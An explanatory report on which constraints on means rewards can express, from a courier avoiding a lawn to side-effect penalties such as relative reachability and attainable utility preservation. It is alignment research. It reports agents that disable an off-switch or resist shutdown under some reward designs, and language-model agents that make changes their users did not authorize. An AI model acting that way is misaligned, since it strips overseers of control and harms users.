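# Rewards on Final States and Whole Trajectories: Which Constraints on Means They Can Express

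## What a reward can depend on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. A designer states the task as a reward, a number attached to what happens, and the agent looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The reward can depend only on the final state or also on what happened along the way. This choice matters when the designer wants to forbid certain ways of reaching a goal, such as walking on the grass to deliver a parcel or lying to make a sale. A rule of this kind is a constraint on means. Whether a reward on final states can express it depends heavily on what the designer's model of the world keeps track of.

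### A courier and a lawn

A courier stands at a garden gate with a parcel for the house. A paved path around the edge of the garden reaches the door in four steps, while cutting across the lawn takes two. The owner forbids anyone to cross the lawn.

In the formal model, a *state* is a description of the world at one moment. Here it is where the courier stands: the gate, one of three places on the path, the lawn, or the door. A reward on states cannot depend on anything the description leaves out. An *action* is what the courier does next, and a *trajectory* (or history) is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to end. Gate, lawn, door is one trajectory, and the long way round is another. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. "Always take the path" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at the gate. The *return* is the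 total reward of a trajectory. Many designers *discount* it by multiplying a reward by some factor below 1 for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that a reward of 7 means nothing until one knows which behaviour ranks above which, and that two reward functions mean the same thing when they produce the same ordering. So a reward *expresses* a constraint in an environment if exactly the policies that respect the constraint and do the task well rank highest. In the garden, "always take the path" has to rank above everything else, including the coin toss. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly this test for a set of acceptable policies. All the acceptable policies must share the highest expected return, and all the others must fall strictly below it. *On The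 Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) requires more. The reward must reproduce a whole ranking of policies, including the bad ones, because training often stops short of the best policy, and the order of the worse policies then matters.

### Same last state, same reward

A final-state reward is a function of the last state alone. It can separate the permitted trajectories from the forbidden ones if, and only if, no last state is reachable by both kinds. The proof takes two lines:

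- If a permitted and a forbidden trajectory end in the same state, both receive that state's number, so neither ranks above the other.
- If they never share a last state, give 1 to every state in which a permitted trajectory ends and 0 to the rest.

More generally, a final-state reward ranks all trajectories with the same last state equally. In the garden, both routes end at "door", so no final-state reward can rank one above the other.

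When the reward depends only on the final state, a policy's expected reward is the sum, over all final states, of the probability of ending there times the reward for ending there. The policy affects only the probabilities, so two policies with the same distribution over final states get the same expected reward. "Always path", "always lawn" and the coin toss share the same distribution, so their expected rewards are equal.

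Chance can break the tie between the policies. Suppose the lawn hides a ditch that traps one courier in ten, and a trapped courier never reaches the door. With a reward of 1 at the door, the expected reward is 1 for the path, 0.9 for the lawn and 0.95 for the coin toss. By the definition above, this final-state reward expresses the owner's rule in that garden, even though a courier who crosses the lawn safely still earns the same reward as one who takes the path. This is unreliable because it depends on the ditch. If the owner fills it in, the policies tie again, and if the path then has a gate that sticks one day in ten, the lawn has the highest expected reward.

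### The numbers

Put a reward of 1 on reaching the door and nothing anywhere else. Without discounting, both routes return 1. Now discount by 0.9 per step, so that a reward on arrival after two steps counts 0.9 × 0.9 of its face value. The lawn returns 0.81 and the path about 0.66. A designer who added the discount only to discourage dawdling has created a reason to cross the grass. (Conventions differ by one step. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, leave the reward for the first step undiscounted, which gives 0.9 and 0.729 and the same order.)

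The first of two repairs is to penalize stepping onto the lawn, using a per-step reward. This kind of reward, also called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, and adds up over time. The courier steps onto the grass after one step, so with a penalty of c the lawn route returns 0.81 − 0.9c, and the path returns more once c exceeds about 0.17. Without discounting, any positive penalty would be enough.

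The second repair keeps the reward on the last state but adds to that state whether the grass is trampled. "Door" then splits into "door, grass intact" and "door, grass trampled", and a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second expresses the owner's rule. This is consistent with the result above, because the permitted and forbidden trajectories no longer share a last state. Adding a record of past events to the state is called *state augmentation*. It works here only if the condition of the grass at the end shows whether the courier trampled it. If the grass springs back before the end, or the courier can comb it upright, the two last states merge again. If a dog can also trample the grass, "grass trampled" no longer records what the courier did.

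In the extreme case, the state records everything that has happened so far. Each trajectory then ends in a different state, so a final-state reward can rank trajectories in any way.

### Four levels

The constraints in the rest of this report sort by the least powerful kind of objective that can express them.

| Level | What the ranking depends on | A lawn rule that needs this level |
|---|---|---|
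| Final-state reward | A number for the last state | Be at the door at the end |
| Per-step reward | A sum of numbers, one for each step | Every crossing counts against the courier |
| Trajectory reward | A number for the whole history, assigned in any way | The first crossing is free, the second is an offence |
| Preferences over probability distributions that no expected reward matches | The whole distribution over histories | Take the path at least half the time; more than half earns no extra credit |

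All of this takes the state as given, here the courier's position only.

The third rule needs a trajectory reward if the state does not record how many crossings there have been. Suppose the courier makes two deliveries and rewards are not discounted. Let P be the total reward of a trip by the path and L that of a trip by the lawn. If one crossing carries no penalty, L + P must equal P + P, so L equals P, and two crossings also score the same as none. A trajectory reward can assign a low number directly to the history with two crossings. Abel and colleagues proved that for some environments and tasks no per-step reward works. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found the same for most tasks in three families, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

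No trajectory reward can express the fourth-level rule "take the path at least half the time, and more earns nothing". Let p be the probability that the courier takes the path. Under any trajectory reward, the policy's expected value is p times the number for the path plus (1 − p) times the number for the lawn, which is a straight line in p. The rule requires p = 0.5 and p = 1 to tie. A straight line with equal values at two points is flat, so p = 0 ties as well, even though it breaks the rule. Subramani and colleagues prove more generally that some goals of the form "make this happen with at least a given probability" cannot be expressed by any function from trajectories to numbers.

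This rests on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from the 1940s. Applied to a finite set of trajectories, the theorem says that preferences over lotteries match the expected value of some trajectory reward exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The most relevant axiom here is *independence*, which requires a preference between two prospects to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third prospect. The half-the-time rule violates it. The owner prefers "always path" to "always lawn", but when each is mixed half and half with "always path", the results are p = 1 and p = 0.5, which the rule treats as equal. The preference has become indifference. Limits on expected harm also violate independence.

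Strict priorities also belong at this level, with a qualification. Suppose the owner ranks policies first by how rarely they lead onto the lawn, and breaks ties by how often parcels arrive. This ordering is lexicographic, like that of a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters agree. Subramani and colleagues note that some lexicographic orderings match no real-valued function, and therefore no expected reward. But in an environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty for entering the lawn still puts the same policies at the top. A reward can therefore pick out the best policies under a strict priority even when it can't reproduce the full ranking, so it matters which of the two a theorem concerns.

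The distinctions between the first three levels depend on what the state records. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, observe that one can turn any utility over histories into per-step rewards by rewarding each step with the change in utility it brings about. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) contains the same construction for states that encode everything so far. The reward at each step is the value of the current history minus the value of the history one step earlier, and these rewards add up to the value of the whole history. Final-state, per-step and trajectory rewards therefore have the same expressive power when the state contains a complete record. Keeping that record takes memory, and Bowling and colleagues warn that a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute such a reward. Abel and colleagues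 add that learning from it gets harder as histories grow longer.

A reward cannot express the half-the-time rule, whatever record the state includes. Whether the rule is broken depends on a frequency across many trips, which even a complete log of one trip does not contain.

### Step-by-step rewards that cancel out

A reward that arrives at every step need not depend on the route the agent takes. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to give an agent hints without changing its task. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential. At every step, the agent receives the potential of the new state, multiplied by the discount factor if there is one, minus the potential of the old state.

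Without discounting, the sum telescopes. Each intermediate potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the total is the last potential minus the first. Suppose the gate has potential 0, the three places on the path have 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the door has 1. The path then gives four rewards of 0.25, which total 1. If the lawn has potential 0.5, crossing it gives two rewards of 0.5, which also total 1. Lowering the lawn's potential to −10 to deter the courier doesn't change this total, because stepping onto the grass gives −10 and stepping off it at the door gives 11. The charge c in the earlier repair worked only because no later reward cancelled it.

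Jenner and colleagues explain that, with a discount, the sum depends on the first and last states and the number of steps. If the trajectory is endless and the potentials are bounded, the last term goes to zero and only the starting potential remains. The shaping then adds the same constant to every policy's return, so it doesn't change which policies are best or, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note, how the others rank.

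Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that potential-based terms are the only additions that leave the best policies unchanged whatever the dynamics of the environment. Jenner and colleagues extended this to cases where the designer already knows that some transitions are impossible, provided the agent could in principle choose between the states that may follow. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case, which is that the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop. A well-known failure, in which a simulated bicycle rider went round in circles to collect its hints, violated this condition. The lawn charge violates it too, because a courier who crosses the grass to the door and walks back along the path to the gate loses c and recovers none of it. A constraint on means should violate the condition, since an addition that can never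 change the best policy can never forbid a route.

### Three questions inside "outcome reward"

People who train language models often contrast "outcome rewards" with "process rewards". The first term conflates three questions: what the reward depends on, when the agent receives it, and what the evaluator can see.

An employer who films the courier's whole walk and pays one sum for it in the evening is using a trajectory reward with a late payment. Another employer, who pays for every metre of progress towards the door, makes many payments, but their total depends only on where the courier began and ended. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same choice in a technical setting: score the final result once, or reward each improvement as it comes. The two give the same total without discounting, but with discounting the return also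 depends on when the reward arrives. If the courier's reward of 1 is spread evenly over the steps of each route, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the lawn returns about 0.86 and the path about 0.77, compared with 0.81 and 0.66 for the lump sum. The lawn still leads, but by roughly half as much.

The timing of rewards can also greatly affect learning without changing their total. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents on household and shopping tasks, where the only reward is usually for success or failure at the end. The method pools many attempts at the same task into a graph and gives each state a potential that falls as its shortest distance to a success grows. Each action earns the resulting change in potential. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a small model trained this way succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time, against 50 per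 cent for GRPO, a standard method that used only the end result.

In the garden, the method gives the gate a potential of 0.81, because the door is two steps away across the grass and each step of distance multiplies the potential by 0.9. Stepping onto the lawn earns +0.09, while stepping onto the path earns −0.081 because the door is then three steps away. Both routes earn 0.19 in total. But Feng and colleagues also compare the actions that different attempts took from the same state, and at the gate, the only decision point, this part of the training signal favours the lawn. A designer who wants the agent to take the path therefore has to build that rule in somewhere else.

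A reward can be meant to treat different routes equally. *TIER* (2026) describes one for models that chain together calls to software tools. Although the reward checks that each call has the right format and runs without error, it gives every valid sequence of calls the maximum score. If two sub-tasks are independent, either order is fine, and scoring answers by their likeness to one reference solution would penalize the other order for no reason. Equal scores are sensible unless the routes differ in something that matters and that the checks leave out, as the two ways to the door do.

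What the evaluator sees also limits what a reward can depend on. Bowling and colleagues separate the designer's stream of observations from the agent's, and allow the designer to see more than the agent does. A designer can also see less than the rule requires. If the employer receives only a photograph of the parcel on the doorstep, any reward the employer computes is a function of the photograph. Two trips that produce the same photograph then earn the same reward, even if the contract mentions the lawn. This is the same argument as the one about last states, with "what the evaluator sees" in place of "last state".

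### The reward hypothesis and the side constraint

Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004: everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. In the terms used here, the hypothesis implies that every goal is at the per-step level or below, given a suitable state. Bowling and colleagues showed that it holds for preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth about how preferences carry over from one step to the next.

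Constraints on means are usually called *side constraints*, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint limits what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, and is not another goal to weigh against the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example of a person bound by the constraint against killing, who may not kill one innocent even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing three.

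A penalty for stepping on the lawn resembles a side constraint as long as the rewards stay fixed. Suppose the path is closed for repairs, the courier must either cross the grass or wait at the gate for a return of 0, and there is no discounting. If the parcel is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.5, crossing returns 0.5 and the courier crosses. If the penalty is raised to 2, the courier waits. But if the parcel is medicine worth 10, crossing returns 8 even with the higher penalty, so the courier crosses again. A designer who knows the maximum value of any parcel in advance can set the penalty above it and get the right behaviour in every case the model contains. Nozick's constraint holds without that knowledge, because it does not depend on the parcel's value.

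## The vase: ruling out side effects

A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. If the reward depends only on the box, a robot that knocks the vase over to save two steps does at least as well as one that goes around it. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change to the surroundings that the task did not require. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would also need penalties for harming the carpet, the cat, a visitor's laptop and an open-ended list of other things.

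### Four versions of the accident

Suppose first that a broken vase stays broken, and that the state includes the vase's condition as well as the robot's position. Then a reward of 1 for ending across the room with the vase intact, and 0 for any other final state, expresses the rule against breaking it. The lawn example worked the same way once the state recorded the trampled grass.

If the robot breaks the vase, sweeps up the pieces and puts an identical vase in the same spot, the last state matches that of a careful trip, so no final-state reward can separate the two. A per-step reward can, by penalizing the step at which the vase goes from intact to broken. If the designer also gives an equal reward when the new vase arrives, the two amounts cancel, like the potentials on the lawn. Some owners would not want the penalty, because a perfect replacement for a supermarket vase may be fine.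 For an heirloom, the designer can instead record each vase's identity in the state, and a final-state reward is then enough again.

Some harms leave no trace in the final state. For example, the robot might pin a visitor against the wall for ten seconds, then roll on and leave the visitor unhurt. A per-step reward can express a rule against this if the state shows the contact while it lasts. As with the lawn, a trajectory reward is necessary only if the rule allows the first contact and the state doesn't include a count of contacts.

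In the last version, the shelf under the vase has a loose bracket, and the vase falls as the robot drives past. The owner does not blame the robot for vases that would have fallen anyway, so the rule is now "do not cause a breakage". Even a full record of the trip may not show whether the robot complied.

### What would have happened otherwise

The robot could make this trip in either of two houses. In the first, its wheels shake the floor and make the vase fall. In the second, the floor is solid, but the bracket happens to give way at the same moment. If the state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase, the two trajectories are identical. A trajectory reward therefore assigns them the same number, although the robot broke the rule only in the first house.

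A more detailed state might include the vibration in the floor and the wear on the bracket. These details help only if they can be used to work out whether the vase would have fallen had the robot stood still, which requires a model of how the house behaves. If "the robot broke it" is added to the state, the procedure that fills in that entry must still determine whether the robot caused the break.

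In a deterministic house with known dynamics, it is simple to run the model again with the robot idle and check whether the vase still breaks. This is harder when outcomes depend on chance. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who walks into the room and has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. The robot should not interfere if the person is going to knock over the vase, or break it itself if the person is not.

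Comparing with the average outcome gives the wrong penalty in both cases. The vase has a 0.9 chance of surviving if the robot does nothing, so suppose the penalty is the shortfall from 0.9. When the person knocks the vase over, an idle robot receives a penalty of 0.9, which it could avoid by grabbing the person's arm. The penalty is also 0.9 when the person leaves the vase alone and the robot breaks it. The comparison has to be with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing and the same chance events had occurred. A simulator can replay those events by fixing its random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

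Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the robot can still miss damage the robot caused. Suppose the shelf holding the vase will collapse at noon, and the robot smashes the vase at 11:55. After the collapse, the vase is in pieces either way, so a comparison made then shows no difference, even though the robot broke it. The penalties researchers have developed mostly implement the rule "do not leave things worse than they would have been", which is different from "do not break the vase".

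### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two choices: what to compare the current state with, and how to measure the difference. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the task reward for action a_t in state s_t, s′ is the *baseline* state used for comparison, d measures the deviation from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a large enough task reward outweighs the penalty for the eggs, while the small gain from a shorter route does not outweigh the penalty for the vase.

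The simplest baseline is the *starting state*. It works if nothing moves except the agent. But if a conveyor belt carries sushi to a restaurant customer who eats it, the starting state becomes unreachable. An agent with this baseline therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop it. This baseline causes another problem when the belt carries a vase towards a drop and the agent's task is to lift it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase survives. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back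 on the belt to end the penalty. Undoing the task's own good effects in this way is called *offsetting*.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing for one step. The rescue counts as a deviation only once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline world also contains a falling vase. The usual fix is to simulate the actual and baseline worlds forward with the agent idle and compare their futures.

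If a designer knows the dynamics of a deterministic environment, a per-step reward can express all three baselines. The starting state is fixed. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, and the inaction baseline depends on the time elapsed, which the state can include as a clock. The designer can compute the counterfactual states from the known dynamics.

### Two measures of deviation

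The difference between two states could be the number of objects that have moved, but moving a chair matters less than breaking it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore measure what the agent can still reach. Let N be the number of steps a policy takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of the expected value of γ^N

with γ at most 1. With γ = 1, it is the highest probability of ever getting there. A first attempt at a penalty is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This *unreachability* measure hits its maximum of 1 at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* averages over all states instead:

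d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and gains do not count.

Suppose γ = 1 and a room has ten vases, each intact or broken, and the robot can reach every position. Breaking one vase cuts off the half of all states in which that vase is intact, so d_RR is 0.5. Breaking a second cuts off half of the remaining states and raises d_RR to 0.75. Breaking all ten raises it to about 0.999. The measure grows with the damage, but it is only about twice as large for ten broken vases as for one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, which would change these numbers but require someone to supply the weights.

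*Attainable utility preservation* replaces reachability with the ability to earn other rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1, …, R_n, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the highest expected return under R_i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

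R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards drop out. The idea is that breaking a vase hampers every goal that involves the vase, and the goal the designer should have written down may well be among them.

Because it uses the absolute value, the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute value with shutdown in mind. An agent that is about to be switched off can earn almost nothing under any reward function, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can attain. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize that increase.

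### The gridworld tests

Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. In the paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues compared every combination of baseline and deviation measure. This is how agents with relative reachability behaved, with γ = 0.99:

| Baseline | Sushi on a belt | Vase on a belt | Box in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish | Rescues the vase | Pushes the box somewhere recoverable |
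| Inaction | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Pushes the box somewhere recoverable |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase | Pushes the box somewhere recoverable |

With the unreachability measure, the agent shoved the box into a corner under all three baselines, because either way of moving the box makes the starting state unreachable. However, the researchers chose β for each penalty and environment using a hidden performance score that already counted the side effects, and a designer who had such a score could use it as the reward.

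In the experiments for their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by choosing the largest weight that still let the agent finish its task. They also used a slightly different method, which rewards the agent for staying able to carry out possible future tasks, but only those that would be achievable if it had done nothing. In deterministic environments this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and they proved that it gives the agent no reason to interfere. One test was the case from the start of this section, with a vase on the shortest path to the goal. Without an extra reward the agent broke the vase in every episode, and with the exact version of the method it never did. With a neural-network approximation, which larger environments require, it broke the vase in 12 per cent of episodes. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, where the exact method ran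 out of memory, the approximation cut side effects from three per episode to about one.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, and attainable utility preservation with nine-step planning passed all of them. A version without planning failed the one that tests whether the agent lets itself be switched off, because it compared only one step ahead. If the agent can still disable the switch at the next step, it loses almost nothing by waiting, so disabling the switch now looks like a small change. In their worked example, the penalty for disabling it is 1, when it should be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

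As few as five random auxiliary rewards kept the agent from wedging a crate into a corner. The penalty needs careful scaling, though. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can earn no more auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the scale, λ, and the agent receives 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

### SafeLife

Each gridworld of this kind has a few dozen states and one possible accident. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for green patterns elsewhere on the grid, and a careless step can start a chain reaction that destroys them.

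In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents there with a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. They compared these agents with others trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
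| Build patterns, still world | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells, still world | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A later sweep of settings on the first task put side effects at just over half of PPO's, so the result for that task is less firm than it looks. A cruder penalty on any cell that differed from its starting value prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation in the second and third tasks. But it again showed the weakness of the starting-state baseline, on a larger scale. In the fourth task, where the world changes by itself, agents with that penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

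Turner and colleagues could not explain why one auxiliary reward worked well when four or eight worked poorly. They also tested the agents in the same environments used for training. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if nobody had touched them. It therefore does not count a vase that would have fallen anyway as a side effect, but it also does not count a pattern that the agent disrupts if the pattern re-forms before the episode ends.

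### Known failures

The stepwise baseline stops an agent from undoing its rescue of the vase, but it also removes the reason to undo real damage. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the broken vase is part of what happens by default, so the agent leaves the door open. The inaction baseline would make it go back and close the door, but that baseline also makes it put the rescued vase back on the belt.

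Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the inaction baseline and letting the task reward protect the task's effects, for example by rewarding the agent for every step on which the rescued vase is intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks also have no single moment of completion, and an agent that receives reward for as long as it runs has a reason to resist shutdown. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph and forbidding the agent to undo anything that follows from the goal, but this requires the causal knowledge that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

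Doing nothing can be a bad standard of comparison. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent driving on a winding road isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because if it stopped steering, the car would crash and ruin them anyway. This resembles the case of the vase smashed at five to twelve, except that here the disaster used for comparison never happens.

Chaotic environments cause the opposite problem. If any movement eventually changes the weather, every action causes a huge deviation from the baseline, and the agent either stands still or has a penalty too weak to restrain it. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities, averaged over all outside disturbances, instead of individual histories. This would help with the weather, but the same averaging gave the idle robot a penalty of 0.9 for a vase that somebody else broke. I don't see a way to solve both problems, because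 averaging discards the information about who broke the vase, while comparing against the exact counterfactual attributes everything in a chaotic world to the agent.

Penalties that measure lost options have a further limit. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that if an agent can move between two states in either direction within k steps, the best returns from those states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) under any reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.996 and a robot that can replace a vase within five steps, that is about 2 per cent of the largest possible return. Breaking and replacing a vase therefore incurs almost no penalty. If the owner cares about the act of breaking, a plain per-step penalty for it works better than any of these measures.

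### Staying able to return

A robot can obey the rule "always stay able to return to the start" without ever going back. Skalse and Abate use the term *modal* for rules like this, which concern what remains possible. They define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action.

Suppose a robot has to fetch something from a cellar, under a rule that it must stay able to get out. In one building the cellar door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot, so the rule permits the trip in the first building and forbids it in the second. But if the task ends in the cellar, the robot's states and actions are the same in both buildings for the whole trajectory. A reward that ranks going down above staying upstairs is therefore right in the first building and wrong in the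 second. A trajectory reward does no better than a per-step reward here, because the buildings differ only in what would happen if the robot tried to leave.

Skalse and Abate's theorem has two parts. First, in any one environment with a known transition function, some per-step reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. Second, no single per-step reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is *vacuous*, meaning that its dependence on the transition function never affects the ranking. Both parts follow almost directly from the definitions. The first holds because substituting the known transition function into the modal reward gives an ordinary per-step reward.

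So a per-step reward can express a modal rule if the designer knows the environment, or if the state includes the relevant fact about it, such as whether the door locks. Skalse and Abate argue that this is not good enough, because the designer would have to list every state from which the robot can return, while the appeal of reinforcement learning is that it works in environments nobody has mapped. They sketch an alternative in which the agent learns, alongside its main task, how well it could do at other tasks such as returning, and the reward depends on those estimates. They did not test it, but attainable utility preservation already works in much this way, with the Q_i as the estimates.

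### Is the world state the wrong thing to measure?

Alex Turner, the lead author of both papers on attainable utility preservation, has a more basic objection to comparing states. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), he argues that people call an event a big deal when it changes what they are able to get, regardless of how much it changes the world. An event can matter to everyone in one place and to nobody elsewhere. An existential crisis can upset a person's sense of what matters without changing the world outside. He thinks researchers should have asked why some things strike people as impactful instead of how to measure impact on the world.

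This is a persuasive account of what people mean by impact, but it settles less about how to design penalties. Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability, which looks like a measure on states, is roughly the special case of attainable utility with one auxiliary reward for each state. Attainable utility also depends on the state description. If the robot's model leaves out the vase, no auxiliary reward can depend on the vase, and breaking it changes none of the Q_i.

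Turner's argument concerns what people can attain, but the penalty measures what the agent can attain under rewards that may be random. In a detailed enough model of the real world, most random rewards would be about the positions of air molecules. Lindner and colleagues give a related example of a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste. Switching to a reaction that produces less waste lowers the penalty, even if the new waste is toxic and the old waste was harmless. Auxiliary rewards could reflect this difference, but only if someone first specifies which waste is bad.

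### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models now send emails, edit calendars and change databases, and some recent work adapts the older penalties to them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having a side effect if it changes a designated part of the outside world compared with a null action, and the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change. This definition adds a test for reversibility to the stepwise baseline and applies to things like ledgers and sent messages. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the Q_i with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models.

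Another approach does not use a counterfactual. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorized. Any other change the agent makes counts as collateral damage, whether or not it does harm. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a series and the agent cancels the whole series, nobody needs to work out what would have happened otherwise. A per-step reward can express this rule by penalizing each unauthorized change, provided the state includes the list.

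Eleven leading models met the user's goal in 89.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, and 12.8 per cent of those successful runs also included an unauthorized change. The 12.8 per cent includes tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and the goal counted as met whatever the agent did. On tasks with clear requests, the rate was 4.1 per cent. Checking the final state only against the user's goal misses all of these changes, but a fuller check of the final state would often find them. For example, a cancelled series is still cancelled at the end. The log of actions is needed when the agent makes a change and then reverses it, like the robot that replaces the vase.

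*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that training agents to avoid such changes has had less attention than testing for them. The paper trained models on examples of mistakes, and none of the variants learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

Without a list of authorized changes, a person or a model has to recognize side effects in the log. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested language models as judges of long computer tasks. The best model correctly labelled 77.7 per cent of critical mistakes but only 24.1 per cent of 232 bad side effects. The judges may not have overlooked the damage, because noticing a side effect but labelling it as another kind of mistake counted as a miss. Still, a reward that relied on these labels to penalize side effects separately would usually fail to apply the penalty.

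## One direction only: rules about patterns of behaviour

A robot moves around a ten-by-ten grid of tiles. At each step it can go left, right, up or down, and it stays put if it runs into a wall. Its owner lets it choose any direction, but it then has to keep going that way. No move breaks this rule by itself. Moving up, for example, breaks it only if the robot has already moved in another direction. Many ordinary rules have this form. An examiner may mark strictly or leniently, but has to mark every script the same way. A clerk who requests a payment must not also approve it.

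The task "always move in the same direction" comes from Abel and colleagues, who use it to show that per-step rewards have limits even when the designer knows the environment perfectly. A designer can penalize breaking a vase because it happens at one identifiable step. But when a robot turns, its current position and action don't show that it has changed direction.

### Three ways to state a task

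Abel and colleagues separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent. They consider deterministic policies, which always pick the same action in the same state, and state tasks in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. For the robot, these are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down".
- A partial ordering of policies. The designer can grade some policies as excellent, some as passable and some as terrible, and leave the rest unranked.
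- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. An example is to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

Their main theorem is that, for each of the three kinds of task, some environment has a task that no per-step reward can express. Abel and Ho informally restate the theorem as holding in any finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, a reward can express each of the three possible sets of acceptable policies.

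Suppose the robot can start on any tile. If "always right" has the highest expected return, moving right must be a best move on every tile, because otherwise the robot could do better by changing its move somewhere. The same holds for the other three directions, so every move is a best move on every tile, and a robot that zigzags has the same expected return as one that goes straight.

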